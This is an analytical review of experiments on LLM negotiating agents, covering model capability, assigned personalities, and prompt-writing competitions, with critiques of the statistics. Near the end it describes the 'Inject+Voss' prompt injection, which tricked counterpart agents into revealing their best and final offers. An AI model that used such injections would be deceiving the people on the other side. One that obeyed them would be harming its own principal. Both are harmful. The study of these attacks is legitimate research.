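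Opus and Haiku may also differ in more than capability. When Opus sold a lab-grown ruby, it asked for $60, and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65. Haiku asked for $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35. Opus may have judged better what buyers would pay, or it may have a habit of asking for more. An experiment with only two models can't separate these explanations, and Liang and Xu, who tested nine models, found that such habits do not always follow capability.

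The estimates may also overstate Opus's skill at haggling. Anthropic points out that the lottery assigned models to people but not agents to deals, so Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities. An agent that finds a keener buyer can get its owner a better deal without being better at bargaining.

### Why the averages for each pairing are hard to read

When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both were Opus. The blogger dgallitelli gives the averages for all four pairings, drawing on the study's technical appendix, and interprets the difference as Opus exploiting a weaker counterpart. The last column below shows what the $2.68 and $2.45 estimates imply for a single item, relative to its price when both agents are Opus.

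| Seller | Buyer | Deals | Average price | Difference from two Opus agents | Difference implied for the same item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Opus | 115 | $18.63 | – | – |
| Opus | Haiku | 93 | $24.18 | +$5.55 | +$2.45 |
| Haiku | Opus | 104 | $18.84 | +$0.21 | −$2.68 |
| Haiku | Haiku | 52 | $19.69 | +$1.06 | −$0.23 |

The averages cover different goods. If Opus sold more bicycles to Haiku and more soft toys to other Opus agents, the first average would be higher even if every agent bargained identically. For the same item, the estimated penalty for buying with Haiku is less than half of the $5.55 gap. Weaker sellers should have received less from Opus buyers, but their average price in the third row was slightly higher. Either the mix of goods differs between rows, or the effects of the two models are not additive.

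The analysis behind the two estimates cannot settle this, because it assumes that the effects do add up. It fits an equation of this form:

price = item + market + *a* × (seller is Opus) + *b* × (buyer is Opus) + error

The item term gives each item its own price level, so sales of the ruby are compared only with other sales of the ruby. But the equation has only one coefficient, *b*, for the buyer's model, so the estimated saving for an Opus buyer is the same whichever model is selling. If Opus saved $4 against one seller model and $1 against the other, *b* would fall somewhere between the two, and the remaining difference would go into the error term.

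Finding an interaction requires one more term, *c* × (both are Opus). This *c* is the same difference between differences that exposed the interaction between hard and soft bargainers. Calculated from the raw averages, it is

18.63 − 24.18 − 18.84 + 19.69 = −4.70

Buying with Opus appears to save $5.55 when the seller is Opus but only $0.85 when the seller is Haiku. If this difference were a real effect of the pairing, it would be larger than either of the separate effects. But it could also come from the mix of goods, and neither Anthropic's main text nor dgallitelli's summary mentions a test with the extra term.

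Such a test would probably not have been decisive. In a balanced experiment, the margin of error on *c* is twice as large as on *a* or *b*, because *c* compares four groups instead of two. Judging by the published p-values, *c* would have to be about $4 or $5 to be distinguishable from chance. The raw figure also goes in the opposite direction from the results for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, where the stronger buyer had a bigger advantage against the weaker seller.

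Agents traded with the other model slightly more often than they would have if the seller's model had no bearing on the buyer's. In that case, there should have been about 125 deals between two Opus agents and 62 between two Haiku agents, but the table shows 115 and 52. Chance could just about explain the difference, especially since no agent can trade with itself. The table evidently covers only the two mixed markets, because the real market alone had more than 115 deals between Opus agents.

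By subtraction, the second all-Opus market had 232 deals, compared with 186 in the first, although the people, belongings, instructions and model were the same. The all-Opus markets averaged 209 deals and the mixed ones 182. Because the two identical markets differed by 46 deals, four markets are too few to show whether strong agents close more deals when all their counterparts are strong too.

Project Deal is evidence against the idea that pairing matters more than capability, at least among one company's models. The more capable model did better as both buyer and seller, unlike Qwen3-Max, which was the best buyer and the worst seller of the three flagships. It is still unknown whether Opus and Haiku also have an effect specific to their combination.

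### Instructions to bargain hard

Participants could also try to influence their agent through instructions. One wanted to seem "nice and not a haggler", while another told the agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". About 41 percent asked for aggressive bargaining, according to dgallitelli. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews to sort participants by whether they had asked for it, then compared the two groups' results.

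Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect. Items from aggressive sellers were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell (p = 0.43), and aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more (p = 0.778). Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1 (p = 0.275).

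That last adjustment may remove part of the effect it is meant to isolate. It rightly removes differences in asking price that arise because some people have more valuable goods, but naming a high price is also a way of telling an agent to bargain hard.

The figures do not support Anthropic's conclusion that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions, or dgallitelli's stronger claim that prompting is a placebo. The estimated effect of aggressive instructions on the chance of a sale, 5.2 percentage points, is close to the 6.6 points for Opus, and neither is statistically significant. For buyers, the p-value implies that aggressive instructions could have saved as much as about $3.30 an item or added as much as about $4.50 to the price, a range that includes a saving as large as the one from Opus.

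The comparison is also uneven because a lottery assigned the models, while people chose their own instructions. Many people had both models, so the effect of the model can be measured within the same person. But those who asked for tough bargaining may have differed from the others in what they owned or how much they wanted to sell it. The agents could follow instructions about style. One participant asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and his agent kept up the persona throughout. Anthropic also acknowledges some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's instructions affect how their agents perform.

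### A disadvantage that people did not notice

After the trading, participants saw their results from all four markets and ranked them, still without knowing that the models differed. Of the 28 people in the survey who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result, which is not a clear preference (p = 0.345). They rated their satisfaction with individual deals 0.2 points higher on a seven-point scale when they had Opus, but this difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.378).

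Anthropic worries that people with weaker agents could lose out in real markets without realising it. The survey gives this some support, but it was small. At least 20 of the 28 respondents would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so a moderate preference could easily have gone undetected. People may also have cared more about what they got than about a few dollars, so someone who badly wanted an item could reasonably prefer the market in which Haiku bought it, even at a worse price.

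Participants may have recognised unfair deals even though the average fairness ratings were close to 4, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. They rated deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). If the two ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, an agent that won in both roles would get higher ratings in one role and lower ratings in the other. These could average out near 4 even if participants recognised every unfair deal.

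Still, these participants could compare four versions of the same market, which ordinary customers would be unable to do. An ordinary customer who sells a ruby for $35 never learns that another agent would have got $65. Anthropic's concern is therefore plausible, even if the survey cannot establish how often people would miss the difference.

### Trading books again and again

One agent in Project Deal bought its owner a snowboard identical to one the owner already had. Bargaining skill does not prevent this kind of mistake, which comes from not knowing enough about the person. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) measured this problem more directly.

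Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a five-minute chat with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched books, haggled and made deals on an open trading floor. To test how well the agents understood their owners' taste, each person also ranked ten books. When any two of these books were compared, the agent agreed with its owner about which was better 61 percent of the time, while guessing would get 50 percent. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but found that the market fell short mainly because of what agents didn't know about their owners, not because they traded badly.

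The researchers then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Repetition reduces the effect of the kind of luck that made the two all-Opus markets in Project Deal differ. Because the researchers changed the instructions themselves, the results no longer depended on what sort of person asks for a tough agent. Anthropic again found that an agent's model affected its negotiating results more than its instructions did. This is better evidence than the null results from Project Deal, but it concerns an agent's own results and does not by itself show whether some combinations of agents work unusually well or badly.

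Agents told to be tough and ruthless did slightly better in the book market, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a *Financial Times* story. Some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted books that their owners ranked lower so that every agent could bring one home. This would look like poor bargaining if each agent were ranked by its own results, but the market was meant to let everyone leave with a book they would enjoy.

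## Agents given contrasting personalities

The people in Anthropic's first market chose how tough their agents should be, and the effect of their choices was too small to measure. The effects are much larger when researchers assign more extreme instructions to one or both sides. In one experiment, two agents with the same disagreeable instructions almost never made a deal. But because the experiment changed both agents at once, it can't show whether one disagreeable agent would have been enough to prevent most deals.

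### Writing a personality into a prompt

Researchers usually give an agent a personality by adding a few sentences to its system prompt, the text a model receives before a conversation begins. Some use role labels. Jeon and colleagues describe their competitive agent as a "cutthroat negotiator" that should push aggressively, and their desperate one as a performer who exaggerates neediness to win concessions. Labels are easy to understand, but each combines several traits. Jeon and colleagues define competitive agents as low in agreeableness and high in extraversion, and altruistic agents as high in agreeableness and neuroticism, so a difference between the two could come from any of these traits.

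Others use trait adjectives. Psychologists often describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) uses seven pairs of opposite adjectives for each trait, such as cold and warm, and sets the intensity with qualifiers on a nine-step scale. At the second-lowest step of agreeableness, the prompt describes the agent as "very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish, very distrustful" and so on.

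Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, propose setting an agent's warmth and dominance as numbers out of 100. They warn that raising warmth from 60 to 70 may not change behaviour as much as raising it from 70 to 80, and that the same setting may work differently in another model.

### Forty-nine combinations of personas

Jeon and colleagues matched each seller persona with each buyer persona, using seven on each side (six personalities and a control). They ran 1,737 games with six models, or about 35 for each of the 49 combinations. The total is consistent with a plan for every seller model to meet every buyer model once per combination, which would take 1,764 games. A price above 50, the midpoint between the two sides' limits, counted as a win for the seller, and a price below 50 as one for the buyer.

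Competitive sellers won 65 percent of their games and cunning sellers 64 percent, compared with 33 percent for control sellers and 15 percent for altruistic ones. The same two personas did best as buyers, winning 63 and 62 percent. Average prices differed by 12 units between the toughest and softest sellers but by only 6 between the toughest and softest buyers, so the seller's persona had about twice as much effect on the price as the buyer's.

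The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of persona. The six models' average selling prices ranged from 40.1 to 55.1. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest average and must often have sold at a loss. About 11 percent of its games were wins or draws, meaning prices of 50 or more, so its other sales must have averaged less than the item's cost of 40.

Jeon and colleagues report that certain combinations gave one side a distinct advantage. Aggressive sellers got high prices from altruistic or cooperative buyers, and prices fell sharply when the roles were the other way round. These are the results to expect if each persona has the same effect on everyone. The overall average price was 49.3. Adding the separate effects of the seller's and the buyer's personas to it gives these predictions:

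| Seller | Altruistic buyer | Control buyer | Competitive buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 46.7 | 45.3 | 40.7 |
| Control | 50.6 | 49.3 | 44.6 |
| Competitive | 59.0 | 57.7 | 53.1 |

The researchers single out the combinations in the two extreme corners of this table, which can be explained without an interaction. An interaction could still exist, but the averages for each persona can't reveal it, because interactions cancel out when averaged over all the counterparts. Finding one would require comparing the 49 individual averages with predictions like these, which the researchers do not report doing. With about 35 games behind each average, an interaction of one or two units would also be hard to distinguish from chance.

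Their statistical analysis also doesn't show whether a competitive seller gains more from one kind of buyer than from another. They trained a program to predict prices from each agent's model and persona, then calculated SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the factors behind it. On average, a competitive seller added 7.3 units to the price and a competitive buyer subtracted 2.7. The simple averages give similar figures, 6.7 and 2.9. An average SHAP value divides the effect of any interaction among the factors involved, so it doesn't show the interaction separately.

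The SHAP values suggest a different interaction, between a persona and the model given that persona. By the researchers' index, personas changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results as a seller about two and a half times as much as they changed GPT-4 Turbo's. The same instruction to "be competitive" may therefore produce very different agents when a firm uses models from different suppliers, whoever is on the other side.

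The instructions for one persona may also have contained a mistake. In the published example, a desperate seller is told to beg "to lower the ZUP you have to spend" (ZUP is the game's currency), which is what a buyer would want. Desperate buyers won 61 percent of their games, while desperate sellers got the same average price as the control. If other desperate sellers had the same instructions, this gap may be weak evidence about the effect of desperation.

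Failed negotiations were rare in this experiment. They counted as draws, along with deals at exactly 50, and draws made up only 5.5 percent of all games. Competitive sellers had nine draws. Even if all nine were failures against competitive buyers, two competitive agents would still have made a deal in about three quarters of their games.

### The same trait on both sides

Keluskar and colleagues got a very different result when they gave both agents the same trait. Their agents haggled over consumer products, such as a replacement remote control, and could name a price, accept an offer or end the talks. Each model ran 100 negotiations under each set of instructions. The table gives the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal.

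| Model | No personality | Very agreeable | Very disagreeable | Disagreeable, milder wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 71 | 1 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31 | 60 | 0 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18 | 26 | 0 | 7 |

A fourth model, Grok-3, never made a deal under any instructions.

The paper gives two deal rates for Claude without a personality, 40 percent in a summary table and 31 percent in the detailed results and the text. The detailed results give an error range of 22 to 40 percent, which fits 31 deals in 100. For 40 deals, the range would be about 30 to 50 percent. The 40 in the table is probably the upper limit of the first range, copied by mistake. Whichever figure is right, Claude's deal rate falls to zero with disagreeable instructions and rises clearly with agreeable ones. DeepSeek's rise from 18 to 26 percent could be due to chance.

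Most of these negotiations failed even when the agents had no assigned personality, while the models Liang and Xu tested against copies of themselves almost always agreed. A persona may have more influence on whether agents reach a deal when the outcome is already in doubt. That could partly explain why two competitive agents usually agreed in the buy-and-sell game, while two disagreeable agents did not agree here. The instructions also differed, since a competitive agent's goal is to win, which requires a deal.

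Agents might also treat "very uncooperative" simply as an order to refuse. To check this, Keluskar and colleagues ran a control in which they instructed agents to keep making proposals but never close a deal. GPT-4o with the disagreeable personality declined to close but haggled almost as usual. It moved away from its opening offer in 90 percent of negotiations, compared with 95 percent without a personality and 63 percent under the control instruction.

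The other models behaved differently. DeepSeek made concessions in 88 percent of negotiations without a personality and 87 percent when ordered to refuse, but in only 47 percent when it was disagreeable. Claude ended the talks at once when its prompt ruled out a deal, but made concessions in 36 percent of negotiations when it was disagreeable. So the adjectives do not have the same effect as a flat order to refuse. However, an agent that haggles and then declines may still be following the word "uncooperative", and the percentages don't distinguish a one-dollar concession from a twenty-dollar one.

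### Whether one disagreeable agent is enough

A same-trait experiment doesn't test the pairing that matters most to someone choosing an agent, where only one side is disagreeable. The table below shows three possibilities that fit GPT-4o's results equally well. The first and third columns of figures are real, and the middle one is hypothetical. The last column is the difference between differences used earlier to find an interaction.

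| Possibility | Neither disagreeable | One disagreeable | Both disagreeable | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One is enough to prevent a deal | 37 | 1 | 1 | 37 − 1 − 1 + 1 = +36 |
| Each does half the damage | 37 | 19 | 1 | 37 − 19 − 19 + 1 = 0 |
| It takes two | 37 | 37 | 1 | 37 − 37 − 37 + 1 = −36 |

If one disagreeable agent is enough to sink a deal, a firm that expects a disagreeable counterpart gains nothing by making its own agent more accommodating. If it takes two, an accommodating agent can save the deal, though perhaps at a poor price. Keluskar and colleagues tested mixed teams only on coding and research tasks. In GPT-4o's research teams, a single disagreeable agent did almost no harm in the lead position, but in the next position it did nearly as much harm as a whole disagreeable team.

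*LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games* (Noh and Chang, 2024) suggests that the effect of an agent's personality depends on the other agent's personality. The experiment gave GPT-4 Turbo agents ten personalities, each high or low in one Big Five trait, and paired each personality with all ten. When two agents had six rounds to divide $100, a disagreeable agent that made the first offer never reached a deal with another disagreeable agent. It did reach deals with agreeable agents, taking $67 on average. But it also never reached a deal with a highly conscientious agent, whose prompt contained nothing hostile. Each pairing played at most ten games, so these results are only tentative.

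Agents given these personalities reached agreement in 64 percent of the games over money and 89 percent of the games over apples, bananas and crepes, where they had more to trade because the two sides valued the foods differently. The disagreeable agent's advantage over the agreeable one was smaller in the food games.

*Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026) describes an experiment in which one agent bargained for road space on behalf of self-driving cars and another on behalf of human drivers. The experiment covered every pairing of aggressive and fair-minded agents. The agents reached agreement in 69 percent of 1,080 trials, and generally did so more often when at least one was fair-minded than when both were aggressive. This suggests that one aggressive agent does not always prevent a deal. Failing to agree also had milder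 consequences than in a sale, because the road was then divided in proportion to traffic.

Eom and Khandwekar (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, gave a personality only to the buyer. Two copies of Gemini 3.6 Flash haggled over 12 items from Craigslist, an online classified-ads site, in English or Korean. The buyer was cooperative, neutral or headstrong. Half the sellers had an extra line in their prompts: "You need the cash quickly." These are the percentages of negotiations that ended in a deal, averaged over the two languages:

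| Buyer | Seller in no hurry | Seller who needs cash | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| Neutral | 31 | 68 | +37 |
| Headstrong | 21 | 73 | +52 |

One headstrong agent is not enough to prevent a deal, and a headstrong buyer's success depends heavily on the seller. The seller makes a much larger difference for headstrong buyers than for cooperative ones, but cooperative buyers had almost no room to improve. Neutral and headstrong buyers both had plenty of room to improve, and the 15-point difference between them could be due to chance.

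Cooperative buyers made more deals than headstrong buyers but paid more, so the extra deals did not make them better bargainers. If the seller's target price is assumed to be the most a buyer would pay, the buyer's gain is how far below that price it bought, as a percentage of the gap between the two sides' targets. Failed talks count as zero. Headstrong buyers had a clear advantage only when the seller needed cash, gaining 37 percent in English and 89 percent in Korean, compared with 24 and 57 percent for cooperative buyers. When the seller was in no hurry, cooperative buyers gained slightly more, with 6 against 4 percent in English and 29 against 24 percent in Korean, but headstrong buyers made only 15 deals with these sellers, too few to trust such small differences.

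What looks like an effect of pairing two personalities can also come from each agent's traits separately. Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, simulated disputes over a jersey bought online and estimated how each agent's own traits and its partner's traits affected the result. More agreeable agents got lower scores in all three models (an own effect), and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also got higher scores when its partner was more agreeable (a counterpart effect).

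The published estimates do not show that agents based on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash walked away more when their personalities were mismatched, although the researchers also conclude that they did. For GPT-4o mini, an agent's own openness made it less likely to stay (−0.18) and its partner's openness made it more likely to stay (+0.18), so the more open of the two agents was more likely to be the one that walked away. Testing whether mismatched agents walk away more often would require adding a term to the analysis for the distance between their personalities.

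### Obedience or disposition

The most serious objection to these experiments is that they measure how well a model obeys loaded words. Anyone who sees "selfish" and "uncooperative" in a prompt can predict much of what will happen. Such wording is common. The low-agreeableness prompt in *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) includes "harsh", "cold" and "hostile". In the games run by Noh and Chang, the agreeable agent's prompt included "yields under conflict", so its poor results against a disagreeable agent are weak evidence about agreeableness itself.

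Keluskar and colleagues tested the objection by rewriting their disagreeable prompt in milder terms, describing the agent as "direct, candid, independent-minded, skeptical of consensus" and more interested in efficiency than diplomacy. Agreement still fell from 37 to 16 percent for GPT-4o, from 31 to 10 percent for Claude, and from 18 to 7 percent for DeepSeek. These drops were 58 to 68 percent as large as those under the harsh prompt.

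The remaining third or so can't be attributed to harsh wording alone, because the rewrite also removed "selfish" and "uncooperative", which describe how to bargain as well as sounding unpleasant. A candid person who doubts the consensus may still be willing to compromise. The control shows that agreement can drop sharply without hostile adjectives, but it can't separate the effect of their tone from the effect of their meaning. Rude messages from the agent don't seem to be necessary either. In the coding tasks, GPT-4o used no hostile language even with the harsh prompt, and its sample bargaining messages are terse but civil.

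Agents can also play a part convincingly without changing the bargain much. Cohen, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Big Five Personality and AI Capability Effects in LLM-Simulated Negotiation Dialogues*, used Sotopia, a simulator in which two characters with written profiles and private goals talk to each other. In 8,686 conversations about prices, GPT-4o mini's assigned traits most consistently affected believability, which includes how well an agent stays in character. The traits also affected how far agents achieved their goals, but had no significant effect on their material gains. A second experiment, on job offers, varied the candidate's personality and the recruiter's openness, competence and adaptability. The paper reports the effect of each characteristic separately, so it does not show which combinations worked well.

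Comparisons with people are another reason for doubt. Kwon and colleagues gave their agents personality profiles drawn from people who had taken part in the same dispute. None of the Big Five traits significantly predicted a person's score in 248 human disputes, but agreeableness lowered the agents' scores in every model tested. The models may have been acting out what the adjectives in their profiles suggest. Tests of prompted personalities are therefore not a sound basis for predicting how agreeable or disagreeable people would bargain.

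If the instruction "concede slowly" reliably makes an agent concede slowly, it may matter little to the firm using it whether the model has anything like a human disposition. But small details of wording can change an instruction's effect. The prompts in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) combine personality adjectives with an instruction to the buyer to accept if the item is really good, which the researchers added to keep negotiations from breaking down. An experiment with that line could easily miss a personality's effect on whether agents agree.

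Eom and Khandwekar told headstrong buyers to concede reluctantly and "only when it seems necessary to avoid losing the deal entirely". In English, when the seller was in no hurry, neutral buyers, who had no such advice, often treated their target price as a fixed limit and walked away. As a result, headstrong buyers in English made more deals than neutral ones, 34 percent against 25. In Korean they made fewer, 60 percent against 74. The researchers had translated both the instructions and the conversation, so the reversal could come from how strongly the Korean wording reads or from how the model bargains in Korean. When they repeated the experiment with Qwen3.7 Flash, headstrong buyers made more deals than neutral ones in both languages.

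## Agents instructed by different people

A researcher who writes "very uncooperative" into a prompt can be fairly sure how the agent will behave. But people who use an agent to buy or sell something write their own instructions, usually hoping for a good deal, so the result may depend on who wrote the prompt on each side. Two experiments studied this, one by paying people for good prompts and the other by holding a competition.

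### One car and two prompts per person

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for agents that haggled over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal created a surplus of $4,000. Each person wrote one prompt for a buyer and another for a seller, and could test them in simulated negotiations as often as they liked.

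Each person who wrote an agent's instructions received a bonus equal to the agent's average surplus across the two roles, divided by 1,000. Someone whose agent always split the surplus evenly earned $2, and failed negotiations earned nothing. These people therefore all had the same goal, and none wanted the car under negotiation more than the others did.

Imas and colleagues then ran each agent against counterparts written by different people to see whether its results stayed similar across counterparts. For comparison, other participants haggled over the same car in person, each playing only one role.

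Many negotiations between agents ended in an even split, and many others ended at zero, the payoff when talks fail. The results were at least as spread out as those of the human bargainers. Ellmo, an AI vendor, reports on its website that the variance was 16.5 percent higher than among humans (about 8 percent higher in standard deviation). A few more failures could produce a gap of that size. If every deal were an even split, raising the failure rate from 10 to 12 percent would increase the variance by 17 percent. Still, the figures are evidence against the idea that handing negotiations to AI makes everyone's results alike.

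### How much follows the author

Some variation would remain even if every author wrote the same prompt, because a language model's output is partly random. According to Ellmo, about 73 percent of the variation in how agents divided the surplus came from "individual buyer and seller fixed effects". This is a second-hand figure, and its meaning depends on the kind of equation behind it, which normally looks like this:

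buyer's surplus = mean + effect of the buyer's author + effect of the seller's author + error

The equation gives each author one number as a buyer and one as a seller. Like the equation behind Anthropic's price estimates, it has no term for a particular pair, so any interaction between buyer and seller is included in the error along with the model's randomness. Ellmo attributes the remainder to randomness alone, but an equation of this form can't separate randomness from interactions. If the figure is accurate, the two together account for at most 27 percent.

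The 73 percent could also be too high, because fitting a separate effect for every author captures some chance variation. If prompts made no difference, the fitted effects would still appear to explain about 2/*k* of the variation when each agent bargains *k* times. That is 40 percent with five negotiations per agent and 2 percent with a hundred.

Imas and colleagues also tried to predict the results from the text of the prompts. They turned each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what a text is about. The embeddings explained 63 percent of the variation in results, while the characteristics of the people who wrote the prompts explained about 17 percent. The agents knew nothing about these people, so characteristics such as personality could affect a negotiation only through the prompts. The measured characteristics evidently did not predict most of what made a prompt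 effective.

*Agentic Interactions* reports that some kinds of people were better than others at getting an agent to pursue their goals, an ability it calls "machine fluency". Gender and personality also predicted results, sometimes in the opposite direction from bargaining between humans. Better models made little difference, whereas in Anthropic's staff market the stronger model got better prices. The two findings may be compatible if both sides in *Agentic Interactions* had the better model, since their gains could have cancelled out.

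### A competition between prompt writers

Vaccaro and Curhan, who proposed setting an agent's warmth and dominance as numbers, had already run a much larger experiment with three colleagues. Walsh describes it in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* as an international online competition held in February 2025, with participants from more than 40 countries. The agents took part in more than 180,000 negotiations.

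In a preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. The people who wrote the prompts could then revise them after seeing how their agents had done. In the final, 197 agents negotiated a job contract, a rental contract and the price of a used chair. Every agent met every other in both roles, so each had 392 negotiations per scenario. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so differences in capability could not affect the ranking. Each prompt began with a standard instruction for the model to forget whatever it knew about negotiation and follow the prompt author's advice.

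The researchers measured each agent's persona from its prompt, not its behavior. They had another model, GPT-4.5, score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly, sociable and understanding) and for dominance (being firm and pressing one's own interests). One of the researchers also scored a fifth of the prompts, and their agreement with GPT-4.5 was 0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 would be perfect.

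A prompt could score high on both warmth and dominance. "Therapist 2.0", which told its agent to build rapport above all and to use whatever it learned to get the most out of the deal, scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. "The Art of the Deal", which told its agent to lie, threaten and never show weakness, scored 0 for warmth and 100 for dominance. An agent whose prompt scored low on both scales could still be hard to bargain with. The prompt "Be the worst negotiator possible" scored 0 on both, and in one negotiation its agent refused to sell a chair for less than $200 to a buyer who could get a similar one for $120.

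### More deals, but less from each

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) says that warm agents "consistently outperformed" cold and ruthless ones in the competition. Warm agents did do better on average across all negotiations, but not when counting only the deals they made. The table below gives the estimated effect of 50 extra points of warmth or dominance on what an agent got. Figures in brackets could be due to chance.

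| Scenario | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all negotiations | Dominance, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used table | +$6 | −$6 | (−$1) | (+$0.50) |
| Used chair | +$3 | (−$1) | +$3 | +$4 |
| Job contract | +112 points | −33 points | (+26 points) | +28 points |
| Rental contract | +226 points | −90 points | (−17 points) | (+10 points) |

When price is the only issue and failed talks count as zero, an agent's average is

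average claimed = deal rate × amount claimed per deal

For the used table, the estimates imply that an agent with a warmth of 25 and a dominance of 50 would make a deal in about 55 percent of negotiations and claim about $56 each time. Raising its warmth to 75 would increase the deal rate to about 77 percent and lower the amount per deal to about $50. The average would therefore rise from about $31 to $38. (The published coefficients are rounded, which is why this gain is slightly larger than the $6 in the table.)

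An agent can rank higher on this average by claiming more in each deal or by reaching a deal more often, and the ranking doesn't show which it did. A seller who must get rid of a chair today would care more about the deal rate, while one with plenty of other buyers might prefer the higher price.

The reports of greater value creation and satisfaction need the same care. In the job negotiation, the two sides got a combined 1,000 points if talks failed, split equally. Pairs that agreed got a combined 4,290 or so on average, and the warmth of the prompt made no measurable difference to that total. Warm agents created more value because they agreed more often, not because they found better contracts. The rental negotiations show the same pattern.

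Counterparts also gave warm agents higher ratings, mostly because more of their negotiations ended in a deal. Among completed deals, 50 points of warmth raised the rating by 0.02 or less, with average ratings of around 5.7. The counterparts were also AI agents. In a separate check on 228 negotiations involving people, AI ratings correlated at 0.58 with the people's own ratings, so they are at best a rough guide to human satisfaction.

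### Haggling and multi-issue contracts

The most useful instruction varied by scenario. For the chair, an author could gain as much from 50 points of dominance as from 50 points of warmth. For the two contracts, only warmth had a clear effect on the average.

The stakes help explain this. A seller could get $40 for the chair from a store and a buyer could get a similar one for $120, so they had $80 to divide, and an agent gained about $41 from an average deal. The $4 that came with extra dominance was about a tenth of that. In the job negotiation, an agent gained about 1,640 points more from an agreement than from failed talks, and extra dominance added only 28 points, less than 2 percent of that gain. An author negotiating this kind of contract had far more to gain by securing an agreement than by pushing for better terms.

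However, dominance did not help agents negotiate the price of the table, although price was the only issue there too. The table negotiation was part of the preliminary round, which used a different set of prompts, so the different result could be due to the agents or the item. Two price negotiations and two contracts are too few to show that the number of issues determines which instruction works best.

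After seeing the first round's results, the 157 people who entered both rounds wrote prompts that were, on average, less warm and more dominant, even though warmth had helped in the first round and dominance had not. The researchers suggest competitive pressure as a possible reason.

The people who wrote the prompts chose how warm to make them, so the estimates may not show the effect of warmth alone. Someone who writes a warm prompt may also write a clearer or more thorough one. In the experiments with assigned traits, researchers knew exactly what they had changed, but their wording was often extreme. The competition's prompts were more realistic, but it provides weaker evidence about cause and effect.

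### Warmth helps the other side more

The researchers also ran an analysis that included the counterpart's warmth and dominance. In all four scenarios, an agent gained more from facing a warm counterpart than from being warm itself. In the table sale, fifty extra points of warmth were worth about $6 to the agent and $13.50 to its counterpart. In the rental contract, the same increase was worth about 230 points to the agent and 325 to its counterpart.

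These figures combine two effects. A warm agent produces extra deals, which benefit both sides, but it also gives up part of the surplus. For the table, if both sides benefit equally from the extra deals, each gains $9.75, the midpoint of the two figures. The warm agent then gives $3.75 of its gain to its counterpart, which leaves it with $6 and the counterpart with $13.50. Dominance had a less consistent effect: a counterpart with 50 extra points of dominance cost an agent about $2.50 on the chair but made no clear difference to its earnings in the other scenarios.

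This is a counterpart effect. The analysis again has no interaction term, so it can't show whether warmth works better against a warm counterpart than a cold one. The researchers tested whether an agent's own warmth and dominance reinforce each other and found little sign that they do. MIT Sloan credits Therapist 2.0's success to the combination of the two traits, but that success is consistent with each trait helping separately.

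The round robin also can't separate the effect of a particular pair from luck, because each pair met only once in each arrangement of roles. The researchers tried to fit a model with a separate term for every pair, but it did not converge.

Based on the published figures, an agent's own prompt accounted for roughly 2 percent of the variation in individual results when negotiating over the chair, 1 percent for the job contract and 3 percent for the rental. For the chair, the agents' average takings ranged from about $10 to $49, with a standard deviation of $4.60, while individual results had a standard deviation of about $31.

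The 2 percent is far below Ellmo's 73 percent, but the two figures measure different things. The 73 percent includes the authors on both sides and treats each author's buying and selling separately. The 2 percent covers only one side and averages over both roles, so it misses an agent that is good at selling and bad at buying. The other 98 percent includes the role, the counterpart, luck and any interaction. The gap is still a reason not to treat 73 percent as a general rule about how much the author matters.

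### Tricks that work on language models

Some of the best prompts relied on methods that human bargainers rarely or never use. One, called "Inject+Voss", had the agent ask counterparts to list their next offers, including the best and final one, and promise that the answer "will not be visible to me". This is a prompt injection, a message written so that a model will treat it as an instruction. In one chair negotiation, the buyer listed $100, $110 and $120. The seller accepted $120, the price the buyer would have paid at a store, and took the whole $80 surplus.

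Inject+Voss was among the best at claiming value, but its counterparts' ratings put it in the bottom 4 percent for satisfaction, which counted against it in the overall ranking. Its prompt injection can win everything from an agent that answers honestly but nothing from one that refuses, so it could easily create an interaction effect in a field where only some agents are protected. GPT-4o-mini was an easy target because it followed instructions closely, which was partly why the researchers had chosen it.

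The overall winner, "NegoMate", prepared for each negotiation by writing out its goals, the importance of each issue and when to walk away. Its prompt was also meant to keep these notes hidden from the other side. NegoMate reached agreement in 81 percent of its negotiations and ranked first for points earned and second for its counterparts' satisfaction. People could prepare this way, but hardly anyone would before each of several hundred negotiations.

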